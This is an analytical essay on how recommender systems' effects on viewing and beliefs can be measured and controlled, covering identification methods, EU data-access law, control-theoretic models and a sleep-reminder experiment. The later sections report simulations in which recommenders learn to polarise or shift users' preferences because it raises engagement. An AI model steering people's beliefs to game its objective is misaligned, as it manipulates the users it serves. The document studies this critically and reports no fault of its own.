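Here $t$ is the week. Viewing depends on last week's viewing (through $f$), last week's recommendations (through $g$) and a shock, which covers everything else that changes what people watch. The platform bases its recommendations on this week's viewing (through $h$) and last week's recommendations (through $r$).

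The auditor wants to know the steerability of consumption, which in this model is simply the difference between what two sets of recommendations, $u$ and $u'$, add to viewing:

$$S(u,u') = g(u') - g(u)$$

The other two terms in the equation for viewing cancel because they are the same under both actions. So the auditor needs to find $g$.

The usual way to estimate a recommender's effect is to compare people who had the same viewing history but got different recommendations. This requires overlap, meaning that every recommendation has some chance of being made after every history. Recommenders tend to violate overlap because they use the history to determine what to recommend. Suppose a platform recommends exactly two cooking videos for each hour of cooking videos a user watched that week. Everyone who watched three hours gets six recommendations, so an auditor can't compare them with people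 who watched three hours but got ten.

Suppose the records show that people who watch three hours one week watch 2.1 hours the next. Half of their viewing might carry over, with six recommendations adding 0.1 hours each (1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1). Or 70% might carry over and the recommendations might have no effect (0.7 × 3 = 2.1). The two explanations fit equally well for every amount of viewing, so more records like these wouldn't help the auditor choose between them.

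An operator can avoid this problem by adding some randomness to its recommendations, as Netflix does. Cheng and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes manage without added randomness, because the variation comes from outside the system.

### Why it takes two shocks

Suppose the platform recommends two cooking videos per hour watched this week, plus half the number it recommended last week. As in the first explanation, half of a user's viewing carries over to the next week, and each recommendation adds 0.1 hours. Ana and Ben start with no viewing and no recommendations.

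| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hours watched, week 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommendations, week 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Hours watched, week 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommendations, week 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Hours watched, week 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

In week 1, a cookery contest on television gets Ana interested, and she watches four hours. In week 2, she watches three hours, 2.8 of them because of her earlier viewing and recommendations. Ben also watches three hours that week because he has friends coming to dinner. Ana still gets four more recommendations than Ben, because the platform carries over some of her eight from the week before. In week 3, she watches 0.4 hours more than he does. The four extra recommendations added those 0.4 hours, so each added 0.1 hours, which is the correct figure.

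The auditor needs to know only what happened in weeks 2 and 3. The shock in week 1 matters because it leaves people with different numbers of recommendations to carry over. The shock in week 2 then brings people with different pasts to the same amount of viewing, which makes the comparison possible. (Real viewing also varies at random in week 3, so the auditor would need to average over many Anas and Bens.)

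One shock alone again doesn't give the auditor enough information, because two people who watched the same amount in week 2 always get the same number of recommendations. If everyone starts from zero and the only shock comes in week 2, everyone gets exactly two recommendations per hour watched. If the only shock comes in week 1, everyone gets about 3.4 recommendations per hour watched in week 2.

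One shock could be enough if users already had different histories, but the auditor can't rely on that. Cheng and colleagues prove that any system of this kind with fewer than two shocks has starting conditions under which the data can't determine the effect.

There is an exception if all the relationships are linear, as in this example, and the auditor has a longer record. Suppose the only shock comes in week 1, and the auditor also sees that week's records. Week 2 viewing is then 0.7 times week 1 viewing, after two recommendations per hour watched. Week 3 viewing is about 0.84 times week 2 viewing, after about 3.4 recommendations per hour. The extra 1.4 recommendations per hour raised the ratio of one week's viewing to the previous week's by 0.14, which again gives 0.1 per recommendation.

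### What can go wrong with the shocks

This method works only if the platform carries over some of its earlier recommendations. If it responded only to the current week's viewing, Ana and Ben would both get six recommendations in week 2, and the comparison would fail. Cheng and colleagues see it as an advantage that an auditor can check how the platform responds, but checking this requires detailed knowledge of the policy, which outsiders often don't have.

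The model also assumes that week 1 affects Ana's viewing in week 3 only through what she watched and was recommended in week 2. If she bought a pasta machine in week 1, she may keep watching pasta videos for months whatever the platform recommends. The auditor would then attribute some of the pasta machine's effect to the four extra recommendations.

An auditor can deal with this by comparing people whose viewing matched over several past weeks. But the longer the matching history, the harder it is to find people who have the same history and different recommendations. Cheng and colleagues show this with data on American avocado sales, where price stands in for the recommendations. When they matched on one past period of sales, they could make every comparison they needed. With nine periods, they couldn't estimate demand at a high price for about half of the sales histories, which covered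 26% of the data. They also tested the method on simulated data, but not on a real recommender.

Outside sources cause a more serious problem if their influence lasts. Suppose the cookery contest airs every other week and adds 0.8 hours to Ana's viewing in week 3. She then watches 3.3 hours, while Ben watches 2.1. The auditor divides the 1.2-hour difference by four recommendations and gets 0.3 hours per recommendation, three times the true figure.

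The main version of the theory requires each shock to be independent of all the others. An appendix requires only that the shock in the final week be unrelated, on average, to what users had watched and been recommended before. This weaker assumption would allow for a one-off news event, but not for a television series or an election campaign that affects the same people week after week, so it will often be false for politics.

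The auditor could try to record the outside sources too. Cheng and colleagues include competitors' performance among the recorded variables in their example of a video platform. But the auditor couldn't tell from the contest's total audience that Ana was watching and Ben wasn't. To correct the estimate, the auditor would need to know what each user saw elsewhere.

Unrecorded beliefs cause two problems. First, a belief can mislead the auditor in the same way as the pasta machine. If the contest convinced Ana that everyone should cook from scratch, that belief may affect what she watches in week 3, and the auditor will again overestimate the effect of the recommendations. Second, the auditor may want to know how the recommendations changed Ana's beliefs, and if nobody recorded those beliefs, the data are compatible with any answer.

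A randomised experiment gives people with and without the conviction an equal chance of getting each set of recommendations, which solves the first problem but not the second.

### Who sees what

Whether an effect is observable also depends on who is looking. The table compares four parties.

| | Feeds and clicks | Beliefs | Other sources | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything on its own platform | Survey answers from some users | Very little | On any user |
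| Outside researcher | Volunteers' screens, public posts, and sometimes internal data | Volunteers' survey answers | What volunteers agree to share | On volunteers |
| Regulator | What it asks the operator for | Only what surveys supply | Data from several platforms, if it asks each one | Results of the operator's tests, on request |
| User | His own screen | His own | All of his own | Only by changing his settings |

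Juan knows more than Facebook does about what he believes and what he hears on the car radio. But he doesn't know which posts the software left out of his feed, or what he would think if it had shown him different ones.

Users may misjudge even their own feeds. Epstein and colleagues asked participants which values they thought X's algorithm promoted. The answers had a slight positive correlation with participants' own values (0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats), but the posts the algorithm amplified ran against those values.

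An operator is in the best position to measure an effect on beliefs because it can randomise feeds and place a survey in each one. The timing of the survey matters. In Piccardi's experiment, questions inside the feed detected changes in anger and sadness that the survey after the experiment did not.

The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 users are angry, and 10% of the angry users answer, compared with 2% of the others. The operator gets 200 angry answers and 160 calm ones, and concludes that 56% of its users are angry when the true figure is 20%. If the operator randomly assigns users to two feeds and compares their answers, this bias may largely cancel out. But if one feed calms people and they stop answering, the bias will differ between the groups.

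Outside researchers usually start by recruiting volunteers. A browser extension can record the posts on a volunteer's screen, and Epstein's team used one to work out, without the company's help, which posts X's algorithm had favoured. But an extension on a computer doesn't record what the same person sees in a phone app.

Data donation can fill part of that gap. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. The file may cover years of use on every device. But it often records more about what someone did than about what the platform showed them, and a list of liked posts is as ambiguous as any other list of clicks. Donors are also unlikely to be typical users, since they have to request the file, download it and trust researchers with it.

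### Access under Article 40

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data that operators hold. Article 40 of the Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (The National Law Review, 2026). ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with designation.

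Researchers can get platform data by two routes. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform, which researchers request directly from the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, but they needn't work at a university. Article 40(4) covers internal data and sets stricter conditions. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* (2026) reports how a Commission representative, Victor Alamercery, explained the difference at a meeting in Paris in November. Posts, likes and shares are public data, while records of what individual users saw and the results of a platform's tests of its algorithms are internal.

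Most questions about a recommender's effects therefore need the second route. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission's official guide, explain how it works. Suppose a researcher in Madrid wants to know which political posts Facebook showed to its Spanish users. She applies through an online portal to the Spanish Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act. The coordinator initially assesses her application and forwards it to its counterpart in Ireland, where Meta has its European base. The Irish authority decides whether she qualifies and whether to send Meta a formal request.

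That decision should take no more than 80 working days, or about four months, though the authority can extend the deadline. Meta can then ask for changes, for example because the data doesn't exist. Commercial secrecy isn't automatically a reason to refuse, but it may mean the researcher has to analyse the data in a secure environment and can't take a copy away.

She also has to know what to ask for. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their internal data, but the catalogues needn't be complete, and researchers may request data that isn't listed. This route has been open only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force.

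Much of the enforcement so far has concerned public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X for breaches of the Act. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists the problems the Commission found with research access, including narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on scraping (collecting data automatically from the site). In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems.

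Under its action plan, X will give eligible researchers free access and stop prohibiting them from scraping public data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has six months, until about January 2027, to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then check them. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that the board of national coordinators had called the original plan "overall inadequate".

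In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were giving researchers too little access to public data. Meta has since made binding commitments in the same set of proceedings, but these concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 2026).

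Even with perfect access to public data, a researcher could not tell what any particular person saw. She could find out how many likes the cousin's post about the rigged count got, but not whether Juan saw it.

Regulators have stronger powers. Article 40(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them request data for themselves (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). The largest platforms must also explain their algorithms to regulators, assess the risks their services create and pay for independent audits (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

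But regulators still depend on platforms to supply the data. Alamercery said in Paris that researchers need to check platforms' data against other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents. The Meta election experiments show why, since Meta changed its ranking partway through and the published study left this out.

The published risk reports don't measure effects on users either. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the reports assess companies against the Act's list of risks and don't address whether the companies are keeping people safe.

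Article 40 could help most with the second kind of problem, measuring the size of an effect. Operators have already run thousands of randomised tests, and a researcher who obtained the results wouldn't have to rely on variation from events such as television contests and dinner parties. But she can't make Meta run a new test, and the old ones probably measured clicks and viewing time much more often than beliefs. Her research must also concern risks in the EU, so studying American polarisation wouldn't by itself qualify her for access.

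The best way to study beliefs is probably to combine sources. The researcher could survey a few thousand Spanish volunteers several times and, with their consent, request Facebook's records of what it showed them. The official guidance says the rules should allow combining platform data with data from elsewhere. Her study would link beliefs to exposure on phones as well as computers, which an extension can't do. It still wouldn't include the car radio. And unless Facebook happened to be testing different rankings on those volunteers, she would need Cheng's assumptions, or similar ones, to separate the feed's effect from everything else.

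## Whether an effect must be observed to be controlled

Facebook's logs don't show whether Juan thinks the vote count was honest. Whether Facebook can still control what he thinks about it depends on whether "control" requires observing the effect. In one sense it doesn't, since people can keep a garden watered with a timer that doesn't measure how wet the soil is.

### Influence, control and feedback control

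An operator has influence over an outcome if its action changes the outcome. Suppose Facebook lowers the weight on predicted replies to save computing time, and users become slightly warmer towards the other party. Facebook has influenced users' warmth, even if nobody at the company was thinking about it. Control is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome, so an operator that controls warmth could raise or lower it by 5 degrees. One way to do this is feedback control, in which the operator measures the outcome, compares it with the target and corrects its action.

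A sprinkler on a timer controls how wet a lawn gets without measuring anything. A sprinkler with a moisture sensor uses feedback, so it skips a day after rain. The timer is good enough in a dry climate but not in a changeable one.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much influence a firm has over the people who use its platform. When the outcome is a single number, it amounts to

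$$P = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|h_i(a) - h_i\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants and $a$ is any action the firm could take. $h_i$ is the current outcome for participant $i$, such as weekly hours of political video, and $h_i(a)$ is what that outcome would be if the firm took action $a$. The formula averages the expected distance between the two over all participants, then takes the largest average that any action could produce.

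Suppose three viewers each watch 5 hours a week. One ranking would move the first viewer to 7 hours and the second to 3, and leave the third at 5. The changes are 2, 2 and 0 hours in size, an average of 1.33. A second ranking would add an hour for everyone, an average of 1. If the firm has only these two options, its performative power is the larger average, 1.33 hours, even though the first ranking doesn't change total viewing. Steerability keeps the sign of each change, so it would be 0 for the first ranking and 1 for the second. A firm can therefore have high performative power without being able to push people in the direction it wants.

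The effect of any single action available to a firm is a lower bound on its performative power, because its most powerful action must have at least as large an effect. Piccardi's experiment on X made participants 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. If X could have adopted the experiment's ranking itself, its performative power over those people's warmth was at least 2.11 degrees, subject to the experiment's wide margin of error. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that the measure can be used to assess either what a platform could plausibly cause or how much its past conduct did cause.

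Competition can also reduce performative power. In a theoretical model by Hardt and colleagues, it can fall to zero when just two firms offer perfect substitutes, because people needn't adapt to a firm they can easily leave. But the definition of performative power doesn't depend on what the firm can measure, so an operator may have a great deal of it over beliefs it has never asked anyone about.

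### A user with two numbers

Control theorists often describe a system with two linear equations:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

The state $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the system at time $t$. The input $u$ is what the controller does, and the output $y$ is what it can measure. The matrix $A$ determines how this week's state affects next week's, $B$ determines how the input affects next week's state, and $C$ determines which parts of the state appear in the output.

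Take a user with an interest in stories about the vote count and a belief about whether it was rigged. Both are in points, counted from where they would have been under the baseline policy, and $u$ is the number of extra recommendations he gets that week. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

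Each week, his interest keeps 90% of its value and gains a point for each extra recommendation. His belief keeps 95% of its value and gains a tenth of a point for each point of interest. His clicks reveal his interest exactly but do not reveal his belief.

The test for controllability uses a matrix with two columns. The first, $B = (1, 0)$, is a recommendation's immediate effect on interest and belief, and the second, $AB = (0.9, 0.1)$, is its effect a week later. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the operator can push the state. A recommendation at first moves only interest, but a week later it has moved belief too, so the columns are independent and the rank is 2. That equals the number of state variables, so the system is controllable.

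Suppose the operator wants to raise a user's belief by 1 point in two weeks and leave his interest where it started, at zero. In the first week, the operator makes 10 extra recommendations, which raise his interest to 10. In the second week, that interest adds 1 point to his belief, while nine fewer recommendations than usual bring his interest back to zero. The test shows only that such a sequence exists. It doesn't account for limits on how many recommendations fit into a feed, and it doesn't show that the user will stay in the final state. In this example he doesn't, because his belief immediately starts fading by 5% a week.

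The observability test stacks two rows, $C = (1, 0)$, which relates today's clicks to today's state, and $CA = (0.9, 0)$, which relates next week's clicks to today's state. Both rows have a zero in the belief column, so the rank is 1 and belief is unobservable. Two users with equal interest will always click identically, even if their beliefs are 50 points apart.

So an effect can be controllable and unobservable at once, at least on paper.

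Now replace the zero in the upper right of $A$ with 0.02, so that people who think the count was rigged become more interested in stories about it. The second row of the test becomes (0.9, 0.02), the rank rises to 2, and belief is observable. An operator could calculate it from two weeks of clicks:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{\text{interest next week} - 0.9 \times \text{interest this week} - \text{recommendations}}{0.02}$$

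Dividing by 0.02 multiplies every error by 50. If a rainy weekend adds 0.1 points to the user's interest, the operator will overestimate the user's belief by 5 points. Reducing a typical error of 5 points to 0.5 would take about 100 independent readings, and the user's belief is unlikely to stay the same for 100 weeks.

The rank test assumes the matrices are known, so it doesn't reveal a worse problem. An operator that learns only from clicks can work out the product of the two links between interest and belief, 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, but not the links themselves. Links of −0.02 and −0.1 have the same product and would produce exactly the same clicks. With these negative links, the recommendations make people trust the count more, and people who trust it more are more interested. An operator that has never asked people what they believe therefore can't tell whether its recommendations increase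 or reduce their trust in the count.

### The argument from unobservability

The tempting conclusion about Juan rests on an argument like this:

1. Controlling an outcome requires correcting one's action along the way.
2. Correction requires a signal of how the outcome is developing.
3. Beliefs give the operator no such signal.
4. So nobody can control a recommender's effects on beliefs.

The sprinkler on a timer is a counterexample to the first premise. In the two-number model (with the zero restored), an operator that makes one extra recommendation every week will bring the user's interest close to 10 and his belief close to 20 without measuring either. This works if the numbers in $A$ are right and nothing else interferes. An operator that wants to move belief by exactly 20 points needs an accurate model, but a propagandist who wants more people to doubt the count only needs to get the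 direction right.

The second premise is true of deliberate correction, but some errors disappear without it. Suppose two users start 10 points apart in belief and get the same recommendations. If the gap shrinks by 5% a week, it is only 0.7 points after a year, and the operator didn't need to know where either user started. The effect of a single outside event, such as a televised debate, also fades. Engineers call a system detectable if every part of its state that can't be inferred from its output settles by itself in this way.

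Detectability doesn't prevent errors caused by a steady outside influence. If Juan's car radio adds half a point of doubt every week, his belief ends up 10 points higher than the operator expects, and his clicks don't show the difference. Detectability also depends on the 0.95 being below 1. If it were 1, the two users would stay 10 points apart permanently. Real beliefs may be closer to that case than the model suggests, since the effects of X's algorithm seem to have persisted after people switched it off.

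The third premise is true of clicks but not of surveys. If an operator surveys 5,000 users with the new policy and 5,000 without it, and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 points, which is precise enough to correct a policy whose effect is 10 points off target. Surveys are much less useful for controlling the effect on one person. Juan's answers can vary by 6 points within a week without a change of mind, and most users never answer. Averages can also hide opposite effects. If the policy makes half the users 10 points more doubtful and the other half 10 points less doubtful, the average will not change.

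The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, but an operator without any signal of belief still can't learn how strongly interest affects belief or notice that its estimate is wrong. The table shows the results after a year of one extra recommendation a week, for four possible strengths of that effect.

| Link from interest to belief | Interest | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
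| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 10.0 | −17.3 |

The clicks are the same in every row, so the operator couldn't identify its row from even a perfect record of them, but it could from the survey. An operator that had expected 17.3 and found 8.7 would conclude that the link was half as strong as it had assumed, and could double the extra recommendations. It could then run for some time without another survey, as long as the link didn't change.

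### What models of the closed loop assume

Control engineers have built many models in which recommendations change opinions and opinions then affect the recommendations. In most of them, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their current opinion and whatever has influenced them. In the simplest version, by De Pasquale and colleagues, opinions run from 0 to 1, and the recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If each recommendation has a weight of 0.1, a user who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.94 after 20 steps, and one who starts at 0.49 falls to 0.06. Showing users random content some of the time keeps them away from the extremes but lowers engagement in the model, which assumes that people engage most with content they agree with.

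This recommender has to know which side of 0.5 each user is on. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, go further and assume that every opinion is "fully-measurable", because a platform can estimate opinions from clicks and comments. In their model, users influence each other but also stay attached to their original opinions. The recommender shows everyone the same position at any one time, like a television channel.

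Users' attachment to their original opinions limits how far the recommender can move them, and the paper gives a formula for the limits. For example, suppose a lone user's next opinion is 20% his original opinion, 60% his current one and 20% the recommended position. Under a constant recommendation, he ends up halfway between that recommendation and his original opinion. If he started at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the recommender can hold him only at opinions between 0.3 and 0.8.

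Sprenger's team compared two ways of maximising engagement. One controller simply recommends the users' current average opinion, while the other knows the whole model and plans 50 steps ahead. In 1,000 simulations with 20 users each, the planner always did better, though usually not by much. In the networks with the fewest connections, the average user's opinion moved by only 0.5% compared with a network that had no recommender. The largest shift was over 90% with either controller. (These are relative changes, so a user who moves from 0.02 to 0.038 has shifted by 90%.)

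Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, analyse a platform that makes the same recommendation at every step, whatever the user's opinion. Suppose each new opinion is 30% the user's original opinion, 30% his current one and 40% the recommendation. A user who starts at −1, firmly against some bill, and always clicks on articles at +1 will settle at about 0.14, slightly in favour, without the platform needing to observe his opinion.

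In the same model, a user can defend himself by clicking less whenever his opinion has drifted too far from where it began. The user then exercises the feedback control, which is reasonable because he has better access to his beliefs than the platform does. But he would have to notice the drift, and people who change their minds slowly may think they always held their present view. The model also assumes that outside factors pull a user back towards his original opinion once he stops clicking, so it can't be evidence that real opinions recover. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of neighbours. The more weight users give to their neighbours' opinions, the longer the effect of past clicks lasts, but the weaker the effect of each new click.

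A controller that sees every opinion can still let opinions run out of control. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, give the controller a score that rewards recommendations in line with users' opinions, which stands in for engagement. The score penalises polarisation, opinions that deviate from where they would settle without the recommender, and overly strong recommendations. If each weight is the same for all users and topics, their condition for a well-behaved design is

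$$w_{\text{polarisation}} + w_{\text{deviation}} > \frac{w_{\text{engagement}}^2}{4\,w_{\text{strength}}}$$

If the weight on the strength of recommendations is 1, the other two penalties must add up to more than 0.25 when the engagement weight is 1, and more than 4 when it is 4. Quadrupling the engagement weight therefore multiplies this threshold by 16. If a design doesn't meet the condition, the score no longer guarantees stable opinions, though the design won't necessarily fail.

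One of their examples has a single user with opinions on two related topics. The recommender always shows him a more extreme version of what he already thinks. The reward for engagement exactly cancels the penalties, so the score stays at zero while his opinions grow without limit. Suppose the recommended position is three times his opinion and the link between the topics has a strength of 0.5. Opinions of 0.1 on both topics then reach 2.0 after two units of time. Nothing is hidden from the controller here. Its objective simply doesn't distinguish this outcome from one in which his opinions stay at zero. (Real opinions have limits, which this model leaves out.)

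*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), a longer treatment by Mariano and Frasca, classifies the ways such designs can fail. In some cases there is no best policy, because another policy always scores slightly better. Their *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) develops controllers that base each recommendation on the opinions of only some users. This reduces how many opinions the controller needs, but it still needs their exact values. Mariano and Frasca name partial observation as a next step.

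### A controller that runs on clicks

The controller in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) seems to refute the third premise. It is designed to keep engagement high and polarisation low, but once running it measures only clicks. A neural network estimates users' opinions from the clicks, and another part of the software estimates how a recommendation to one user affects the others.

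As with the petition for a recount, what the clicks reveal depends on what the recommender shows. Some of the simulated users click with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}e^{-4(x-p)^2}$$

where $x$ is the user's opinion and $p$ the position of the recommended article, both between −1 and 1. Put Juan at 0.6 and his cousin at −0.6. If both see a neutral article, at 0, each clicks with a probability of 62%, and the controller can't tell them apart. If both see an article at 0.5, Juan's probability is 98% and his cousin's is 50%. The controller adds small random changes to its early recommendations, though mainly to learn how users affect each other.

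But the controller can do without surveys only after its neural network has used many of them to learn which clicks go with which opinions. For each example, the researchers show each user a fixed position for 100 steps, wait for opinions to settle and then ask users to state their opinion as a rating. They collect 375 examples for training and 125 for testing, which takes 50,000 steps. This would take 137 years if a step lasted a day, and almost six years if it lasted an hour.

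The results are encouraging within these limits. With 15 simulated users, the controller scored about 9.3% lower on polarisation and about 1.3% higher on engagement than a version that ignored the connections between users. In the simulations, the outside influence on each user is his own initial opinion, which never changes. An election campaign would change how clicks relate to opinions while the controller was running, and the operator would have to collect new ratings to detect the change.

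The evidence for all of these controllers comes from mathematical proofs and simulations. Both assume that people form opinions by weighted averaging, with weights that the researchers chose. To use one of the controllers on Facebook, an engineer would have to estimate these weights for real users, and would again face the problem of the four identical click records.

### Influence that nobody chose

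In the cases discussed so far, someone was trying to change beliefs or keep them stable. A recommender might also learn to change people's preferences because doing so raises its score.

Suppose a feed shows a user ten posts a week on one topic. He clicks on five in ten gardening posts and three in ten political ones, but after four weeks of politics he gets hooked and clicks on eight in ten. Software that maximises this week's clicks will show him gardening. Over 20 weeks, gardening brings 100 clicks and politics brings 12 + 128 = 140. Software that maximises clicks over 20 weeks will therefore show him politics, although no engineer told it to change his tastes and it doesn't measure them. It could learn to do this by trial and error on enough similar users.

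The two-number model shows when this incentive exists. With the zero in place, belief has no effect on clicks, so changing it can't raise the score and any change is a side effect. With 0.02 instead, one extra recommendation a week eventually raises interest to 16.7 points rather than 10, and the additional 6.7 come from the change in belief. Software trained on clicks can then raise its score by changing beliefs, through the same link that makes those beliefs faintly visible in the clicks.

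Hardt and colleagues draw a general distinction between learning and steering. Suppose a model would make 20 errors per 100 predictions on existing data. Once the operator deploys it, users start behaving more predictably, and it makes only 15. The improvement of 5 comes from steering, because the users changed while the model stayed the same. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering.

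Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can learn to shift users' preferences even if its model doesn't plan ahead. In their simulation, each model learned only from immediate results, but an outer procedure repeatedly copied the best-performing models, and this made the simulated users change more. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a recommender by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise total reward over time. The recommender learned to polarise simulated users early because polarised users were easier to please later.

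In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new policy would shift users' preferences before anyone used it. They then penalised policies whose predicted shifts departed from those the designer considered safe. They too tested the method on simulated users. With real users, the penalty would be only as reliable as the predictions, and if the training data contained only clicks, the predicted shifts could be in the wrong direction without anyone noticing.

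Later simulations suggest that planning can make the shifts larger. In one network, Sprenger and colleagues included a radical user whose opinion stayed fixed at 0, while the other five users started between 0.59 and 0.83. Both controllers moved the others towards the radical, although neither had been told to radicalise anyone. Everyone had to receive the same recommendation, so drawing the others closer to him made it easier to please them all. The controller that planned ahead shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average and came 57% closer to its engagement target in the long run. The researchers doubt that a real platform could achieve such gains, because it would have to know how stubborn the radical was.

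In most of the other simulations, the planner caused only slightly larger shifts than the controller that just matched current opinions. Most of the influence therefore did not depend on foresight and would remain if an operator banned long-term objectives.

A serious objection is that these results rest largely on simulation. The researchers write the rule for how simulated users change, and if that rule lets recommendations alter preferences in ways that raise the score, a good enough algorithm will find those recommendations. The simulations therefore show what the software would do with such users, but not how many real people are like them or how large the shifts would be. The software may also be rarer than the early papers suggest. De Pasquale and colleagues report that recommenders based on reinforcement learning are still largely experimental and not widely deployed.

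That is only partly reassuring, because A/B tests can have the same effect. An operator that tests several policies and keeps the one with the most engagement is selecting for steering as well as for accurate prediction, as the outer procedure did in the simulation by Krueger's team. The result also depends on how long the test runs. In the gardening example, gardening leads by 30 clicks to 28 after six weeks, but politics leads by 36 to 35 after seven.

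Studies of real people support parts of this account. Gauthier's experiment found that switching on X's algorithm changed some political views, and the MovieLens study found that watching a film changed what people expected of similar ones. Neither tested whether an algorithm had learned to cause such changes because they increased engagement. To test that, an operator could randomly assign users to a policy trained on either immediate clicks or engagement over several months, and survey their preferences before and after. If the long-term policy shifted preferences more, and the users whose preferences it shifted also became more engaged than similar users in the other group, that would be good evidence that the policy had learned to steer preferences.

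## How much control operators, users and regulators have in practice

Each controller in the simulations was the only one changing its feed. On a real platform, the operator, its users and governments all try to change the same feed, with different tools and information.

### A campaign to get people to sleep

Operators have the most direct control. They can change the objective, edit a weight or add a rule, and every feed changes soon afterwards. They also record what people do next. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms used this control to discourage late-night viewing, but late-night viewing increased.

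Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May, its software gave the reminders a small bonus in this group's rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. Luo and two co-authors compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 from the control group.

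About 18.5% of the treated users got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. These are intention-to-treat figures, so they include treated users who never got a reminder. Among people who got one because of the bonus, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so over the eight days the bonus directly changed at most one of a user's roughly 3,200 videos.

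The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth.

Luo's team thinks the recommender learned from the campaign. Previously, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little data about their taste. The reminders supplied that data, and retraining then changed the feed. Consistent with this explanation, treated users' feeds shifted away from books and cars and towards games, anime and sport, which tend to appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity videos. Viewing of live streams, which a separate system handles, didn't change.

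But nobody observed the learning directly, and some of the figures fit that explanation poorly. The share of games in the feed rose by 3.9% during the campaign, while the share of celebrity entertainment, which the software had supposedly undersupplied, rose by only 1.5%. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had been getting a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups of users weren't statistically significant. And people who stay up later may watch different things, so the extra viewing may have changed the mix of videos rather than the reverse.

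The rise in late-night use is much harder to doubt, at about 36 times its standard error. That standard error is too small because the calculation treats eight days of one person's use as eight independent observations, but even in the worst case the rise would be about 13 times its standard error.

### When the measured proxy misleads

The platform ranked videos by predicted viewing time, likes, shares and similar behaviour. These are measurable proxies for what people value, and they don't include sleep. When a tired viewer watched a video of a singer telling him to go to bed, the platform recorded the view as another sign that he liked singers.

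A proxy can mislead even if it is closely related to the outcome that matters. Suppose every video has a quality $q$, meaning how much the viewer gets out of it, and a pull $c$, meaning how hard it is to stop watching. Both increase viewing time, but only quality makes the viewer glad the next morning that he watched:

$$\text{viewing time} = q + c, \qquad \text{gladness} = q - c$$

If $q$ and $c$ vary independently across videos, with variances of 4 and 1, the correlation between viewing time and gladness is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. An engineer who compared the log with a survey would conclude that viewing time was a decent guide to gladness.

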